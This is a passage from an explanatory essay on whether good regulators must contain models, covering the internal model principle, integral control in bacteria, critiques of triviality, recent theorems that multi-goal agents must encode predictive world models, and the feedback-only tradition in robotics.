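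*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* treats even the repaired versions as close to trivial. A commenter, evidently Wentworth, agrees fully about the original theorem and partly about Wentworth's own version. A trivial result can still be true and useful to a designer, but it cannot support Conant and Ashby's conclusion about the brain. A brain that met their standard might work entirely by habits that evolution and experience had adjusted. To show that a regulator must store something like a model, Wentworth had to add further conditions, including a penalty for storing information and tasks that the regulator receives only after it has selected what to store.

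## The internal model principle in control engineering

Control engineers proved a result of this kind within a few years of Conant and Ashby's paper. In *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, Francis and Wonham (1975) considered a controller that must completely cancel a persistent disturbance, even when the properties of the system it controls (the *plant*) change slightly. They proved that such a controller must act on the measured error and contain a dynamical copy of the process that generates the disturbance (the *exosystem*). In 1976 they extended the result to mildly nonlinear systems under constant disturbances. Engineers call this family of results the internal model principle.

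### A cold store on a hot day

Suppose the sun adds d = 10 degrees to a cold store and the cooler contributes u, so that the store is y = u + d degrees above its target temperature. *Proportional control* cools in proportion to the error. With u = −4y, the equation becomes y = −4y + 10, so y = 2. A higher gain leaves a smaller error (a gain of 99 leaves 0.1 degrees), but no gain removes it, because without an error there would be no cooling. A high gain can also make the error grow. If the cooler responds one step late, a gain of 4 produces errors of 10, −30, 130 and so on.

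*Integral control* adjusts the cooling in proportion to the error and keeps the adjustment:

u(t+1) = u(t) − 0.5 y(t)

The table starts from u = 0 and shows what happens when the disturbance stays at 10, and when it starts at 10 and rises by 1 each step.

| Step | Constant d: u | Constant d: y | Rising d: u | Rising d: y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | −5 | 5 | −5 | 6 |
| 2 | −7.5 | 2.5 | −8 | 4 |
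| 3 | −8.75 | 1.25 | −10 | 3 |
| 4 | −9.375 | 0.625 | −11.5 | 2.5 |

Against the constant disturbance, the error shrinks to zero and u settles at −10. The cooler then runs at that level with no further input, because when y = 0 the rule reduces to u(t+1) = u(t). The controller has stored the disturbance with its sign reversed, and the rule that keeps the stored number fixed is a copy of the disturbance's rule, d(t+1) = d(t).

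Against the rising disturbance, the error settles at 2 and stays there. The controller copies a constant, and the disturbance is now a ramp. To keep up with it, the controller needs a second stored number v for the slope:

u(t+1) = u(t) + v(t) − 0.5 y(t)
v(t+1) = v(t) − 0.1 y(t)

If this controller takes over when the error is 2, with v = 0, the next errors are 2, 1.8, 1.5 and 1.17, and they eventually shrink to zero. By then v has settled at −1, so the cooling increases by one degree per step even though the error is zero.

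These cases show why the copy is necessary. For the error to stay at zero, u must equal −d at every step. But while the error is zero, the error signal contains no information about d. The controller must therefore generate −d by itself, which it can do only if its rule produces the same kind of signal as the exosystem.

Ashby's argument that error control can never be perfect therefore holds only for a controller without memory, such as the proportional one. The integral controller gets its information from past errors. In the constant case, these add up to 20, and half of that sum is the 10 degrees of cooling it ends up storing. So error control can eventually become perfect against disturbances the controller can generate. It can't be perfect from the start, and each new change in the disturbance causes another run of errors.

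Ashby was right when the disturbance is unpredictable. If d takes an independent random value at each step, the integral controller always acts to cancel a disturbance that has already passed, and the variance of the error is a third larger than if the cooler had done nothing.

### A copy of the source and not of the plant

The integral controller contains no description of the cold store. Suppose the cooler ices up, so that each unit of u has only half its usual effect and y = 0.5u + d. The error now shrinks by a quarter at each step instead of a half, but it still goes to zero, and u settles at −20. A cause-controlled regulator that measured the sun's heat perfectly and set u = −d would leave the store five degrees too warm, because that rule is correct only when the cooler works normally. Once the first errors have passed, error control does better here than cause control, although Conant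 and Ashby called error control demonstrably inferior.

The designer still has to know the direction of the control input's effect on the plant and its rough size, but the controller itself doesn't need this information. If b is the effect of one unit of u, the rule works for any b between 0 and 4. Outside that range, for example if somebody wires the cooler backwards, the errors grow. *Adaptive and Switching Internal Model Design* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) extends this separation to stable systems for which the designer has no model in advance. Its methods place a model of the *signal* outside the main feedback loop. The internal model principle doesn't require a model of the plant, though engineers sometimes build one into a controller, as in the Smith predictor, which compensates for a delay.

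The robustness requirement makes the copy necessary. If the cooler never changed, the cause-controlled rule u = −d would cancel the sun's heat perfectly without copying anything. A store so well insulated that the sun had no effect on it would also have zero error without a copy. *Adaptation and regulation with signal detection implies internal model*, by Eduardo Sontag, replaces robustness with the condition that the output react to sudden changes in the input, which rules out the insulated store. Sontag describes the internal model principle as a "mold" for many theorems, each with its own assumptions.

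The principle is firm for linear systems, but as Ruffini notes, no equally general theorem is available for nonlinear ones without extra assumptions about the plant. Nonlinearity can also change what the controller has to copy. *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* (Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2021) states the requirement as the ability to reproduce the input that holds the error at zero. Suppose the store's temperature depends on the square of a disturbance that varies as a sine wave. The cooler then has to produce a constant plus a wave of twice the original frequency, so an oscillator at the disturbance's own frequency would not help.

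According to *Robust Decoupled Input Filtering for Internal Model Principle-Based Output Regulation* (2026), the controller needs a copy of every component of the exosystem's motion, repeated for every error it has to remove, and even then the principle guarantees only that the errors eventually vanish. It gives little information about how large they grow before then.

The copies also have to be exact. A constant has no frequency or shape to get wrong, which is one reason *Regulation without calibration* (Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues, 2025) calls integral control the clearest success of regulation theory and the reason most industrial controllers exist. An oscillator has to match the disturbance's frequency. Without correction, an oscillator with a 24-hour cycle would drift half a cycle out of step with a disturbance with a 25-hour cycle in 12.5 days. Error feedback would keep correcting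 it but would never bring the error to zero. Sepulchre and colleagues think exact copies are unrealistic in practice. They suggest that regulators should aim to get discrete events right, such as the moments when a pendulum passes its lowest point, and let the motion in between vary, though they admit that nobody has a theory of this yet.

### Wonham's abstract version

Cognitive scientists and AI researchers have been more interested in a version that does without linear equations. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, uses only sets of states and rules that take each state to the next. The exosystem evolves by itself and drives the controller and the plant. Wonham makes four assumptions:

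- *Internal stability.* From any starting point, the whole system settles after finitely many steps into a set of states in which the exosystem's state fixes the states of the controller and the plant.
- *Perfect regulation.* Once the system has settled, the outcome is always on target.
- *Error feedback.* While the outcome is on target, the controller's next state depends only on its present state.
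- *Exosystem detectability.* Somebody who knew the rules and watched the settled controller for long enough could work out which state the exosystem had started in.

The conclusion has three parts. While the outcome is on target, the controller follows a definite rule of its own, α_C. That rule keeps step with the exosystem's rule α_E, so that

α_C(γ(e)) = γ(α_E(e))

where γ(e) is the controller state that goes with exosystem state e. Finally, different exosystem states always go with different controller states. The equation has the same form as the one for a record that simplifies a room's temperature to cold, mild or warm, but here the copy loses nothing.

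The last part has a short proof. Suppose two exosystem states corresponded to the same controller state. By error feedback, the controller would then pass through the same sequence of states in both cases. An observer watching only the controller could not distinguish the two exosystem states, which contradicts detectability.

The controller u(t+1) = u(t) − y(t), a variant of the cold store's, meets all four assumptions if the disturbance d is constant and has a finite number of possible values. The cooler reaches u = −d after one step and stays there, so each value of the disturbance has its own value of u.

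The assumptions already contain much of the conclusion. Internal stability supplies the function from exosystem states to controller states, and error feedback supplies the controller's own rule for changing state. Harwood's explainer *The Internal Model Principle* (2025) treats detectability as a convention about labels. If two states of the world never lead to different behaviour in the controller, one can merge them. Wonham allows the same move, replacing the exosystem with the part of it that the controller can observe. But then a controller that never changes state also counts as a perfect copy of the world, because all the world's states have been merged into one.

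Wonham also proves a converse to the usual design rule. If regulation is robust, meaning that it stays perfect over a rich enough range of parameter changes, the controller must use error feedback and therefore contain the copy. Wonham says the result captures only a primitive kind of intelligence and leaves learning and problem-solving unexplained.

### Integral control in bacteria

The best-known biological example is the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which finds food by changing how often it tumbles to face a new direction. When the concentration of a nutrient jumps, the bacterium's tumbling rate changes, then returns to its usual value over the next few minutes even though the nutrient is still there. This lets the bacterium respond to the next change. Earlier theory and experiments had shown that the rate returns accurately despite large changes in the amounts of the proteins involved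 and their reaction speeds. Yi, Huang and colleagues explained this robustness as integral control in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (2000).

*Biochemical integral feedback control* (2025) describes the bacterium as adding up the difference between its present tendency to tumble and the usual one, and storing the total as methyl groups attached to its receptors. Sontag works through a model with two quantities, the free and the bound receptors, whose sum B obeys dB/dt = y, where y is the gap between the receptors' activity and its normal level. Up to a constant, this is the cold store's rule in continuous time. As with the iced-up cooler, most of the machinery can vary without spoiling the result. According to *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli*, the central properties depend only on the reactions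 that attach and remove the methyl groups.

So the bacterium carries a copy of a very simple exosystem, one with a constant concentration. By the same arithmetic as for the cold store, a steadily rising concentration should leave it with a lasting error, in this case a lower tumbling rate. That error would be useful, since tumbling less keeps the bacterium swimming towards the food.

The evidence supports integral control in this organism better than it supports a general law for living things. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* (2023) points out that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare, and that a cell may do well enough with near-perfect adaptation. The principle doesn't apply to such a cell. For example, the cold store's proportional controller, with a gain of 99, removes 99% of the disturbance without storing anything.

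### Thobani's bicycle

In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (2024), the philosopher Imran Thobani objects that neither the 1970 theorem nor the internal model principle establishes anything significant about models. The paper lists researchers who have used one or both as proof of stronger claims. For example, a 2013 psychology article cites Conant and Ashby to argue that the brain must build and use a model of its environment that can simulate possible futures. Advice for new robotics students cites both results to argue that learning an optimal policy entails learning a model.

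Thobani argues against Conant and Ashby with the example of a golf green sloped so that the ball always rolls into the hole, whatever the putter's angle. By their definition, a putter held at any fixed angle, say 63 degrees, would then be a model of where the hole is, just as ploughing every morning would be a model of the weather.

Thobani argues against the internal model principle using the example of a bicycle with a suspension spring. The exosystem is the ground under the front wheel, described by its height and by how much the height is about to change. The plant is the frame, and the controller is the spring. Regulation is perfect when the bicycle is level. Thobani stipulates that each change in height is half the one before, and zero once a change falls below 0.1, so a rise of 0.8 is followed by rises of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, and then flat ground. Each ground height gives a different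 spring length, and the length stops changing once the ground is flat. All four of Wonham's assumptions hold, and the spring qualifies as an internal model of the terrain.

Yet nobody could take the spring off the bicycle and use it to predict the terrain ahead. Its length matches the terrain because the terrain is pressing on it. Requiring the exosystem to have no causal influence on the controller while regulation is perfect would exclude the spring, but Thobani answers that people who cite the principle don't check for any such condition. Even with this condition, a rock on a beach would pass the test. Suppose high and low waves alternate. A high first wave throws the rock up the beach for good, while a low one drags it down to the seabed. The rock's radioactive decay acts as a clock. From the rock's position and its clock, one could work out the height of every later wave, although no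 later wave affects the rock.

In Thobani's view, something is a genuine model only if an agent can use its variables to predict variables in the target system, in a way that helps explain the agent's success. Thobani adds that the model may also have to run for a while without input from the target.

The bicycle and rock examples challenge the definition of "model" more than they challenge the theorem. The rock meets the definition, but it fails internal stability as Wonham words it, which requires the system to reach the matched states from *every* starting point. A rock carried from the beach to the seabed would stay permanently out of step with the waves. Thobani states the internal stability assumption more loosely, as the controller's state being a function of the exosystem's state.

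The bicycle passes, but the spring does nothing to regulate it. If a rigid rod replaced the spring, the bicycle would still be level whenever the ground was. A further condition, that regulation must fail if the controller's state could not change, would exclude the spring and the rock but keep the cold store's integrator. The integrator also comes close to meeting Thobani's stricter standard. Its stored −10 amounts to a forecast that the sun's heat will stay the same. The cooler uses this value, which would persist for as long as the sensor showed no error.

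However, Thobani is right about how people have used the principle. An integrator cannot compare courses of action, so a proof that some controllers need integrators does not support the claim that brains or robots must simulate possible futures.

### Clocks, noise and beliefs

Harwood accepts the proof but thinks the principle can't show that anything good at steering the world must contain a world model. Two accurate clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton, show the same time, so each would count as a model of the other, yet smashing the Brighton clock would not affect the one in Aberystwyth. Wonham's internal stability again offers a partial answer, because two clocks that start an hour apart stay an hour apart, whereas an integral controller responds when the disturbance jumps from 10 to 15.

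Other criticisms by Harwood have no such answer. The copy covers only the states in which everything is already going well, and the theorem doesn't describe how the controller steers the system back from a bad state. The theory doesn't represent the controller's actions separately, since a single rule determines how the controller and the world change together. It also excludes chance, because a controller that runs by itself cannot stay matched to a partly random world.

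Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) raise a related difficulty in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*. A controller that has to keep the outcome within a margin despite noise must keep reacting even while the outcome is acceptable. A thermostat that holds a room between 19 and 25 °C does this, so it violates the error-feedback assumption.

They also rebuild the theorem and find it hard to justify its assumption that each state of the exosystem corresponds to exactly one state of the whole settled system. A lamp in the cold store that flashed on its own cycle would violate this assumption. Without it, they can still show that the controller models the whole settled system, including the plant and the controller itself. This result resembles the claim in Conant and Ashby's title, but "models" here means only that the controller's states are a consistent simplification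 of the system's, which may leave out almost everything about the plant.

Baltieri and colleagues connect this kind of model with Bayesian reasoning, in which an agent starts from a belief and revises it as evidence comes in. They reverse the map, so that it goes from each controller state to the outside states compatible with it, and this gives the controller an attributed model. Suppose a building needs extra heat in the morning and evening but not in the afternoon or at night. A controller can alternate between two states, A and B, where A stands for the belief "morning or evening" and B for "afternoon or night". When the controller moves from A to B, the new belief is correct.

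This is a very limited kind of reasoning. The beliefs are lists of possibilities without probabilities, and no two lists overlap. More importantly, the controller changes its belief without using any evidence, because it runs by itself when it is on target. Bayesian agents ordinarily use observations to narrow down their beliefs, which the later theorem of Virgo and colleagues allows for.

This reading also fits Wonham's remark, quoted by Baltieri and colleagues, that the exosystem is a "convenient fiction" for specifying the disturbances to be cancelled. The heat that reaches a cold store depends on clouds, the season and how often somebody opens the door, and none of these obeys d(t+1) = d(t). The designer writes that equation because constant disturbances are the ones the controller has to remove completely. The copy inside the controller therefore records the designer's specification,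 and it matches the actual disturbances only as far as the designer chose well.

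## Agents with many goals must hold a predictive model

A cold store's integrator has only one task, so one stored number is enough. A regulator with many different tasks needs much more information, and since 2021 several authors have proved theorems about how much. These theorems are the best argument so far that good regulation requires a model in something like the everyday sense.

### Remembering for an unknown decision

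The main result of *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* is about what a regulator must remember. The regulator sees X, keeps some record M of it, then sees Y and must act using only M and Y. Y also determines which of many problems the regulator has to solve.

Suppose the airport's night crew hears the forecast in the evening and leaves a note for the morning crew, who have to decide whether to plough. If a punctual morning is worth £10,000 and ploughing always costs £3,000, as before, the night crew only needs to write "plough" or "don't". They would write "plough" whether the forecast implied a 0.75 or a 0.65 probability of moderate snow, since both are above the break-even point of 0.3.

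Suppose the cost varies and the airport learns it only in the morning. At £7,000, ploughing pays only if the probability is above 0.7, so the crew should plough after the first forecast but not after the second. If the cost can be anything up to £10,000, then for any two different probabilities there is some cost at which the crew should decide differently, so the note has to give the exact probability. It still doesn't have to distinguish a clear sky from a blizzard, since ploughing is useless in both. It would have to if the morning crew might also need to decide whether to book hotel rooms that only a blizzard would fill, at a price not yet known.

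Wentworth proves that under four conditions the memory M is equivalent to the posterior, the probability of each system state given X:

- The regulator makes the best possible decisions, judged by expected utility.
- Information arrives in at least two instalments, and the regulator has to keep something from the first until it decides.
- Storage is costly, so the regulator keeps as little as it can without making worse decisions.
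- The later information can select enough different problems. Whenever two observations imply different posteriors, at least one of the possible problems has different best answers under the two.

If a regulator stores as little as possible, its memory and the posterior can each be worked out from the other. As in the single-decision version, forecasts with the same posterior call for the same action, so the regulator records them identically. If two forecasts imply different posteriors, the fourth condition guarantees a problem for which their best answers differ. A regulator with the same memory after both forecasts would respond to that problem in the same way each time and be wrong at least once, so its memory must differ.

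The regulator can encode the posterior in any form, so the note could use percentages, odds or coloured counters. The storage condition matters more, because with unlimited paper the night crew could copy out the whole forecast and leave the morning crew to interpret it. Even when all four conditions hold, the memory is only a belief about the present state, not a predictive model. The note gives the probability of snow, but it doesn't have to describe what ploughing does to a runway.

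Perfect decisions are the least realistic of the four conditions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces them with a limit on average losses. Suppose an agent (this literature's usual term for a regulator that pursues goals) has to bet for or against an event that has a probability of 75% after one history and 25% after another. The right bet is for the event after the first history and against it after the second. An agent with the same memory after both must bet for the event with the same probability after both, so its probabilities of betting wrongly add up to one. A wrong bet wins 25% of the time where the right one would win 75%, so it forfeits two-thirds of the achievable success. Averaged over the two histories, the agent forfeits at least a third. An agent that does better than this must remember something that distinguishes them.

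Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a similar result for an agent that has to learn from experience which of several environments it is in. If two environments require different actions in the same situation, a nearly optimal agent's memory must tend to differ between them when it reaches that situation, though it need not if one action works well in both. They also show a gap in such results, since an agent might remember which environment it is in without its memory containing the probabilities of each action's outcomes there. To recover those probabilities, they have to add goals that each test a one-step prediction, and assume that the memory is good enough to estimate how well each action serves those goals.

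### Goals of depth n

Richens and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, derive a predictive model from an agent's behaviour alone. Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′ never changes. The agent can always see its current state and can eventually reach any state from any other.

A goal specifies states to reach or actions to take now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form a sequence, and the *depth* n is the number of goals in it. Goals can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either complete a series of repairs successfully or find an engineer and report the fault. The better choice depends on how likely the repairs are to work and how likely the robot is to find the engineer.

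The agent is a policy that gives exactly one action for each history and goal. An agent with *failure rate* δ achieves every goal of depth up to n with a probability of at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable. If the best possible agent would fix the machine or alert the engineer 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must do so at least 54% of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works or was trained.

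They prove that such a policy determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.106 at n = 50 and 0.024 at n = 1000. Even a poor agent must hold accurate information if its goals are long enough. With δ = 0.9, an agent needs only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but if it achieves that on goals up to a depth of about 9,000, the error is again at most 0.024.

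The guarantee is weak for rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the permitted error at n = 1000 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.0015. That is larger than the probability itself, so the agent might treat the event as impossible.

### Either-or questions

The proof recovers the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose somebody wants to know how often a room at 18 °C reaches 19 °C after 15 minutes of heating, and the agent that controls the heater will accept any goal. They offer the agent two alternatives. It can press a red button, then heat the room from 18 °C ten times and reach 19 °C on *at most* k of those attempts, or it can press a blue button, make the same ten attempts and reach 19 °C on *more than* k of them. The buttons only show which alternative the agent has chosen.

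Between attempts, the agent has to let the room return to 18 °C. Because it can always do so eventually, the only uncertainty is how many of the ten attempts succeed. The agent cannot influence this, so its best policy is to press the button for the more likely alternative. If the true probability is 0.6, the choices look like this:

| k | Probability of at most k successes | Probability of more than k | Best choice | Choices open to an agent with δ = 0.5 |
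|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.166 | 0.834 | more than k | more than k |
| 5 | 0.367 | 0.633 | more than k | either |
| 6 | 0.618 | 0.382 | at most k | either |
| 7 | 0.833 | 0.167 | at most k | at most k |

The best agent switches from blue to red at k = 6, and the true probability is 6/10. An agent with δ = 0.1 must switch at the same point. An agent with δ = 0.5 can choose the less likely alternative if it is at least half as likely as the other. It may therefore switch at 5, 6 or 7, which gives an estimate anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7. More attempts give a finer estimate. Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21, because each attempt adds two steps and pressing the button adds one. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome produces the whole model.

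The questioner observes only the agent's first actions, not its internals. The proof also doesn't require the agent to be competent at every goal of depth n, because for each transition it uses only about as many goals as there are attempts.

These goals are still complicated, since "at most five successes in ten attempts" covers 638 different sequences of success and failure. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) uses simpler goals, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. Suppose the true probability of success is 0.3. Given a choice between one success and three failures in a row, the best agent chooses the failures, because their probability is 0.7³, or 0.343. If the alternative is four failures in a row, it chooses the success, because 0.7⁴ is only 0.240. Those two choices place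 the probability of success between 0.276 and 0.318. With longer runs, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, which is faster than the general bound of Richens and colleagues.

### Agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues also prove that no similar result holds for agents whose goals must all be met at the next step. Such an agent can be perfect even if its behavior gives no information about the size of any transition probability.

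To warm a room from 18 to 19 °C in the next 15 minutes, an agent only needs to know that turning the heater on is more likely to work than leaving it off. It should turn the heater on whether the chance of success is 0.6 or 0.9. The proof uses the extreme case of an environment where all actions have the same effect. Every policy is then optimal for immediate goals, whatever the transition probabilities are. An observer who sees only the policy cannot rule out such an environment, so any given transition probability could have any value between 0 and 1.

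This helps to explain why the 1970 theorem proves so little. Conant and Ashby's regulator makes a single decision, which only requires ranking the available actions. A sequence of goals can force the agent to compare the chances of two long series of events, and the result depends on how large the individual probabilities are.

### Recovering models from trained agents

To test the extraction procedure, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random moves, with ten agents for each amount, and then applied a simplified version of the procedure to them.

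With questions of depth up to 50, the mean error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents that had learned from 500 moves and 0.034 for those that had learned from 10,000. The error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which the agent's average failure rate was at most 0.04. Asking questions deeper than n made little difference. For the most experienced agents, raising the maximum depth from 50 to 600 reduced the error only from 0.034 to 0.031, because the agents had imperfect information.

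All these agents failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still worked because the agents did well on average.

The experiment is seriously limited because its agents were model-based. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its random moves and used these estimates to plan. The results therefore show that a questioner can recover an existing model from an agent's choices alone, but not that an agent without an explicit model would acquire one.

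*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026), by Letcher, Fellows and colleagues including Richens, supplies some of the missing evidence. It covers agents trained by model-free methods, which learn *Q-values*. A Q-value is an estimate of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose the only reward in a maze is at the exit. The Q-value of a step then depends on how far the next square is from the exit, so steps to two squares at the same distance have the same Q-value. Q-values for a second goal elsewhere in the maze will usually distinguish the squares, much as distances from several masts locate a phone.

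If the outcomes of actions are uncertain, each goal gives one linear equation for the probabilities of the next states, so in general an observer needs as many goals as states to solve for them. In practice, fewer were often enough. In a small four-room maze, Letcher and colleagues recovered the dynamics almost perfectly from one goal when moves were certain, four when there was wind, and twenty when the agent could be teleported at random.

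Their most striking result came from Reacher, a simulated robot arm. They trained the agent on only four goals, all about the arm's position, but the recovered model accurately predicted the arm's velocity too. Policies trained entirely inside that model were nearly optimal at making the arm reach particular angular velocities, which the original agent had never practised. The method uses the agent's Q-values and the reward function as well as the agent's choices, so it requires more access than the method of Richens and colleagues.

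Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, and that one of the main reasons for avoiding explicit models no longer applies. The first conclusion is right if "model-free" means lacking the information in a model. But the robot arm's agent learned by a model-free method and still acquired that information. The theorem gives designers no reason to think they must build a separate model into the machine.

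### Random choices and hidden states

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees the true state. Cifuentes drops both assumptions.

An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the red and blue buttons, and then does its best, succeeds half the time. The best possible success rate is at most 1, so the coin-tosser's failure rate on these questions is at most 0.5, even though its choices reveal nothing. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be below 0.5. An agent that meets this standard must press the better button more often than the worse one whenever the gap between the alternatives is wide enough, and the questioner can look for the point at which its preference changes. Allowing random choices makes the error bound larger. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.19 at depth 51 and 0.032 at depth 1001, compared with 0.105 and 0.024 for an agent that never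 acts at random.

The result for hidden states is odder because it covers even an agent that observes nothing. Suppose the heating agent has no thermometer. The goals have no time limit, so if it switches the heater on and off at random, it will eventually have turned the heater on ten times when the room was at 18 °C. The chance that at most k of those attempts succeed is the same as for an agent that can see the temperature. The only decision that takes skill is which button to press at the start, and for that the agent needs to know the transition probability.

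Cifuentes acknowledges that, strangely, the agent can achieve its goal without ever finding out that it has. If the goals referred to what the agent observes instead of the true state, an agent for which everything looked the same could be optimal while knowing nothing about its surroundings. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false. So we can conclude little from the extension about a practical agent that has to navigate with poor sensors.

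Nayebi deals with goals that do refer to observations, treating each as a bet on whether certain observations will follow if the agent takes certain actions. An agent with a small average loss must usually bet correctly on events whose odds are far from even. This standard allows an agent to fail completely at some tasks, as the agents in the 2025 experiment did.

But simple bets are not enough to recover the probabilities. For example, a machine might show either an endless row of zeros or an endless row of ones, with zeros having a probability of 0.6 in one world and 0.9 in another. The best bet on any future sequence is the same in both worlds, so even a perfect gambler's choices would not distinguish them. Nayebi solves this by letting the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds. An agent that prefers the event to a lottery with a 55% chance of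 winning, but not to one with a 65% chance, reveals that the event's probability is between those values. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no mistakes, the typical (root-mean-square) error is at most 0.05. If the agent's average loss is 1%, the limit rises to 0.15.

### Having the information and using it

These extraction theorems show that somebody can calculate a model from an agent's choices. Richens and colleagues say this doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for planning or anything else.

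Their environment has 20 states and 5 actions, which gives 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. With 25 attempts per question, a printed table of 50,000 button presses would be enough to answer all the either-or questions. If the table also included directions from each state to every other, a machine could satisfy the proof's requirements just by looking up its next move. It would never calculate a probability, but its table would contain a good predictive model in the theorem's sense. Thobani's stricter standard, which requires an agent to use a model's variables to make predictions, would exclude this machine.

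A reasonable reply is that whoever printed the table must have got the information from somewhere, and that a table covering every goal would be impossibly large. According to Cifuentes, the number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially, with n in an exponent of an exponent. An agent with limited memory that can handle any of these goals has to work out its answers when it receives the goal, and an obvious way to do that is to simulate what its actions would do. I find no proof of this last step in any of these papers, though, and the argument needs it to show that the agent uses the information as well as containing it.

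The standard of competence is also very demanding. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an agent's action depends only on the goal and the present state, and the agent is not optimal, it will exceed any given failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. This happens because small flaws compound. An agent with 99% of the best agent's chance of success at each of 100 steps has only 37% of the best agent's chance of completing them all. The error bound cannot shrink towards zero for these suboptimal agents, because at some depth they no longer meet the theorem's conditions.

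Lu and colleagues therefore test an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 50 attempts, their bound on the error is 0.044, compared with 0.075 from the 2025 proof. Their bound never falls below 0.031 as attempts increase, so the older bound is better for long goals. Their procedure also takes the true probability as an input, so it is suited to checking whether an agent knows something the examiner already knows.

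The result also depends on the environment never changing. If the room's insulation deteriorates during the ten attempts, the questioner is no longer measuring a single probability. Richens and colleagues infer from their result that where nobody can learn the dynamics well enough to plan far ahead, no agent can have a guaranteed success rate on long tasks, and agents will have to keep learning as they go.

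An agent that has to cope with changes in its environment needs more than transition probabilities. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), Richens and Everitt proved that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of such changes must have learned a causal model. For example, a room's warmth and its thermometer reading may rise in the same step. An agent can plan well in that room without knowing which causes the other, but it needs to know if somebody might hold a match to the thermometer. Nayebi points out that even exact transition probabilities, which describe what each action would do, don't determine what *would have* happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently.

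Finally, the theorems apply only to agents with many goals. An ordinary thermostat has a single fixed goal, so nobody can offer it a choice between at most six successes and more than six. The same is true of the cold store's integrator and of a bacterium adjusting how often it tumbles. More generally, Nayebi states that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test. If the owner of a room only wants it at 20 °C, the thermostat doesn't need an estimate of how likely the room is to reach 19 °C from 18 °C.

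## The case that feedback is enough

A thermostat pursues its one goal without making predictions. Several psychologists, roboticists and philosophers have gone further, claiming that animals and capable robots mostly do without predictions too. In their view, an animal or robot that can keep observing the world and correcting its behavior has little use for an internal model of the world.

### Looking instead of remembering

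In 1991 the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks summed up this approach as "The world is its own best model." Brooks was arguing against robots like Shakey, which researchers at SRI in California built around 1970. Shakey turned camera pictures into a logical description of its surroundings, which a planning program used to work out a sequence of actions. Brooks thought it succeeded only because its builders had lit the walls carefully and kept the rooms bare except for large painted blocks. In the 1980s, engineers working on a driverless vehicle for the US military tried to build a three-dimensional model of the road ahead and plan a path along it, but the models were often badly wrong. Two teams then got vehicles to drive by finding the road in the camera image and steering to stay on it.

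Jon Connell, in Brooks's laboratory, built a robot called Herbert that wandered around offices collecting drinks cans. Herbert stored nothing for longer than three seconds, and the parts of its program did not send each other messages. The part that found cans parked the robot in front of one, and the arm started to move because the wheels had stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so Herbert would also carry off a can that someone handed to it. On the way home, it followed different rules at doorways depending on how far apart its fingers were. Brooks warned that Herbert only seemed to plan paths and build maps.

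The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg had made a similar point in 1984 with imaginary vehicles. One has two light sensors at the front, each wired to the wheel on the opposite side. If a lamp is on the left, the left sensor receives more light, the right wheel spins faster, and the vehicle turns towards the lamp. If each sensor is wired to the wheel on its own side, the vehicle turns away. Onlookers readily call the first vehicle aggressive and the second timid. Braitenberg argued that inventing such a machine is much easier than working out from its behaviour how it works.

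Randall Beer used simulated evolution to design agents with small neural networks. In one task, an agent slides left and right beneath falling objects and has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Successful agents moved back and forth under an object before catching or avoiding it. Beer analysed the network, the body and the object as one system, and described the discrimination between shapes as building up during this scanning.

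William Powers gave the view its most general form in the 1970s, as perceptual control theory. He held that people and animals use error feedback to keep what they perceive close to a reference value. Higher loops set the reference values for lower ones, so a driver's wish to stay in lane ultimately sets the target position of the hands. One of his demonstrations uses two rubber bands knotted together. The experimenter moves one end around, and a participant holding the other end tries to keep the knot over a dot on the table. The participant's finger traces a near mirror image of the experimenter's, though the participant only needs to watch the knot.

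By Conant and Ashby's definition, the participant's hand is an excellent model of the experimenter's, because the position of one determines the position of the other. But the participant can do the task without predicting where the experimenter will pull next.

### The Watt governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder based a 1995 argument about the mind on the device that James Watt used to keep steam engines at a constant speed. The engine's flywheel turns a spindle with two hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

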